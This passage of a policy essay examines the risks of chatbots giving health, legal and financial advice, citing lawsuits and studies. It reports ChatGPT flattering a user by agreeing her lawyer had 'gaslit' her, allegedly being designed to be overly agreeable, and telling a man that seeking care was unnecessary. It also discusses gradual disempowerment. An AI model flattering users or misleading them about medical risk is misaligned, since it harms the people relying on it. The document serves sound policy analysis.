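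The advice also had consistent faults. It relied on rules of thumb, and it told people who had lost their jobs to cut spending too sharply, even when they had enough savings to avoid it. Vereckey's *AI financial advice is surprisingly good* reports that following the advice given to women led to about $50,000 less wealth at age 60 than following the advice given to men. About two-thirds of the difference in recommended stock funds arose because women and men wrote different requests. The rest arose because GPT-5.2 recommended less stock when an otherwise identical request was labeled as coming from a woman.

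The simulation shows the quality of the advice better than its effect on real savers, who ignore some of the advice they hear and lead more complicated lives. "Debt" was among the most prominent words in the respondents' requests, but the simulated people can't borrow. This simplification may explain part of the gap between the simulated people's savings and the respondents'.

People with the least experience of AI also gained less. Their requests led to lower recommended saving rates and almost $100,000 less wealth at age 60 than experienced users' requests did. Choukhmane told Vereckey that many of the people who would benefit most from advice have few resources. If they also have the least practice asking for it, better models alone may not close the gap.

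### Institutions that change slowly

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) expect AI to transform society, but at a pace set mainly by how fast people and organisations change. They think existing institutions provide stability but need serious reform. They also want society to become more resilient, so that its safety doesn't depend only on well-behaved models.

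They disagree with people who treat existing rules and professions as fixed. They accept that slowing change can provide valuable time, but cite bans on AI-enabled legal advice as an example of preserving the status quo for its own sake. Their approach would be to ask why so many people can't get a lawyer. For example, a court could simplify its forms so that claimants need less help from people or AI.

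Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) argues that safety concerns slow the spread of AI in high-stakes uses. This argument fits organisations better than individuals. A hospital has to test and approve a system before letting it decide which patients to treat first, but a patient at home can ask ChatGPT how urgently they need care without anyone's permission. Nearly three in ten American adults already ask AI about health every month.

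Slow institutions may delay the harm from organisations adopting AI, but they also delay the safeguards, so they affect both sides of the lead-time rule. If individuals change their habits in two years and regulators need six, this slowness is a reason to start work on safeguards earlier.

### A loss of control without an alarm

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) raises a concern that the harm formula can't capture. The researchers argue that economies and governments serve people's interests partly because they depend on people's work, spending and cooperation. As AI takes over these roles, institutions have less need to respond to people. Each replacement may look sensible because the AI is cheaper or better, so there may never be a single event that makes people reconsider.

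Under this view, good advice doesn't solve the problem. If AI never made an error, the formula would give an expected harm of zero, yet people could still lose the ability to take back the decisions they had delegated. A high error rate might slow this loss by making people less willing to delegate.

This argument is theoretical, and private decisions about health or savings are only a small part of it. Someone who lets a chatbot choose a pension fund still has their job and their vote. Such decisions would matter more to the argument if most savers did the same and no longer understood the choice well enough to object to how their money was invested. Anthropic's study of disempowerment in Claude conversations looked for a similar problem in individual users, but a count of conversations can't show whether institutions still depend on people.

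Regulators who take this concern seriously would need to know how many people use AI and whether people can still manage without it. They could test the latter during an outage by checking whether patients and savers found another source of advice or put off their decisions.

### Many people, few models

When many people consult the same few models, their mistakes may no longer be independent. Suppose a million people ask a question that AI gets wrong 1% of the time. If the errors are independent, the number of people who get a wrong answer averages 10,000 and almost always falls between 9,700 and 10,300. If everyone gets the same answer, usually nobody is wrong, but one time in 100 all million people are. The average is still 10,000, but only the shared error could overwhelm a court or move a market.

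Real chatbots fall in between. Florida's complaint quotes the randomised health study on two users who described a brain haemorrhage in very similar words. The chatbot told one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. The same model can therefore give different people different answers, which makes its errors less uniform but no less dangerous to those who receive them.

In the financial simulation, however, models from two companies gave similar advice, so a saver who checks one chatbot against another may learn little. GPT-5.2 also mentioned Vanguard's investment products in 7% of its answers, although almost nobody had named the company in their request. If many savers followed such suggestions, an unnoticed preference in one model could move a lot of money.

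A market crash might make people's decisions even more alike. Choukhmane and colleagues found that GPT-5.2 recommended holding less in stocks when a request mentioned economic uncertainty. In a crash, many savers would mention it in the same week and could all get advice to sell. The researchers didn't test this, and human advisers can also follow the crowd. But an annual average of errors and losses would not show the risk until such a sell-off had happened.

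### Lawsuits and state laws

American states have begun to restrict chatbots that pose as licensed professionals. California's Assembly Bill 489, in force since January 2026, prohibits AI products from using titles or wording that imply a licensed health professional is giving the advice. A bill introduced in the New York Senate in 2025 would go further by making a chatbot's owner liable for some kinds of advice that only a licensed professional may give. These measures concern what a chatbot claims or does, regardless of how many people use it, so regulators don't need to measure usage first.

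A pending case in Illinois tests whether older licensing laws apply. *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work* (Kalish, 2026) describes the insurer's allegations. Graciela Dela Torre had settled a disability claim in January 2024. A year later, her lawyer told her that she couldn't reopen it. She uploaded the correspondence to ChatGPT and asked whether the lawyer had "gaslit" her. ChatGPT agreed that he had. She then dismissed her lawyers and used ChatGPT to produce more than 60 filings, one of which contained an invented citation.

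If the allegations are true, this is an unusually clear example of delegation, because ChatGPT's answer led her to reject professional advice. The case also shows why an estimate of harm should include parties who never used the chatbot, since Nippon had to respond to the filings.

Nippon accuses OpenAI of interfering with the settlement, helping Dela Torre to abuse the legal process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI replies that ChatGPT is a helpful tool that improves access to justice, and that software which predicts words can't have the knowledge or intent that some of these claims require. Nippon responds that OpenAI is the defendant and is responsible for its tool, and alleges that OpenAI knew about the chats through its own monitoring. Kalish points out that Nippon relied on a law written for unlicensed individuals, although Illinois also has a 1917 law that bans corporations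 from providing legal services.

State attorneys general have focused on consumer protection. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that eight states filed separate suits in October 2026. They allege that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to be overly agreeable, that the company misled consumers about its safety, and that ChatGPT can give dangerous medical advice. They want courts to order changes to ChatGPT and impose financial penalties. OpenAI points to its parental controls and other protections for young users, and says it will keep working with experts and the states. The suits came after Meta agreed to an $18 billion settlement over children's safety (Levy, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*, 2026), so states had recent experience suing technology companies.

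Private plaintiffs have brought similar claims. Tech Justice Law's *Winters Complaint* (2026) alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly misdiagnosed a man and convinced him that seeking medical care was unnecessary and potentially lethal. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice*, which appears to cover the same case, reports that he delayed care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism, a blocked artery in the lung.

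Usage data seems to have played little part in these lawsuits. Florida's attorney general, who sued in June 2026, cites individual conversations, academic studies, surveys and a newspaper's review of 47,000 chats to support the claim that ChatGPT is unreliable and dangerous. The complaint also mentions that ChatGPT has millions of users in Florida, but does so to establish the court's jurisdiction. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* cites OpenAI's figures on health questions when discussing one of the private suits, but only to show how common such questions are. The relevant records in the Nippon case are one person's chats.

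A court has to decide whether a company wronged someone, and one well-documented case can be enough, so lawsuits tend to come after serious harm. They are also more likely to involve dramatic, easily traced harms, such as a death after a long conversation with an AI, than a slightly worse pension for a million savers.

### Earlier warnings

The number of users rises when people try AI, whether or not it harms them. The following measures would track the less certain factors in the formula, and some could change before serious losses appear.

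| Indicator | What it would warn of | Who could collect it |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful errors on a fixed set of realistic questions, and how often several chatbots make the same one | Rising or shared errors | Government AI institutes and universities |
| Patients who arrive late for treatment after AI told them to wait | Injuries and deaths | Hospitals and poison centres |
| The share of users who ask what to do about a decision that is hard to undo, and don't mention checking elsewhere | More unchecked acting | AI companies, with outside researchers |
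| Court users who bring AI-written papers or advice to the help desk | Missed deadlines and weak claims | Court staff |
| Customers who give an AI agent permission to move money | Decisions that nobody reviews | Banks and brokers |
| People who have no doctor, lawyer or adviser to turn to instead | The loss of alternatives | National statistics offices |

The measurement in the first row would reduce the uncertainty about the error rate, but measuring a 1% rate to within 0.2 percentage points takes about 9,500 graded answers. The questions should come from ordinary users, because a doctor's summary of a case may include details that a patient would leave out. Anthropic plans to build tests for high-stakes subjects such as health and law, with particular attention to people who have no other source of help. An independent body would need to run the same tests on every major chatbot to find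 errors the chatbots share.

Hospitals could help estimate the average loss, the most uncertain factor. Staff could ask patients whether an AI advised them before they came in, and what it recommended. Cases where patients were treated late but recovered are especially useful as a warning because they should be more common than lasting harm. If there were 30 such cases for every lasting injury, hospitals would see as many of them in a month as lasting injuries in two and a half years. Hospitals should also record patients who came in promptly because an AI told them to, or the count would include only harm.

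Court staff are already well placed to notice problems early. Alaska's court system tried to write advice for the public on safe and risky uses of AI, but found that the same use could be either, depending on the case. It now trains clerks, librarians and self-help staff to talk to people who bring in AI-generated drafts. If those staff also kept a tally of the mistakes they saw, the court could learn about a common error before it led to hundreds of defective filings.
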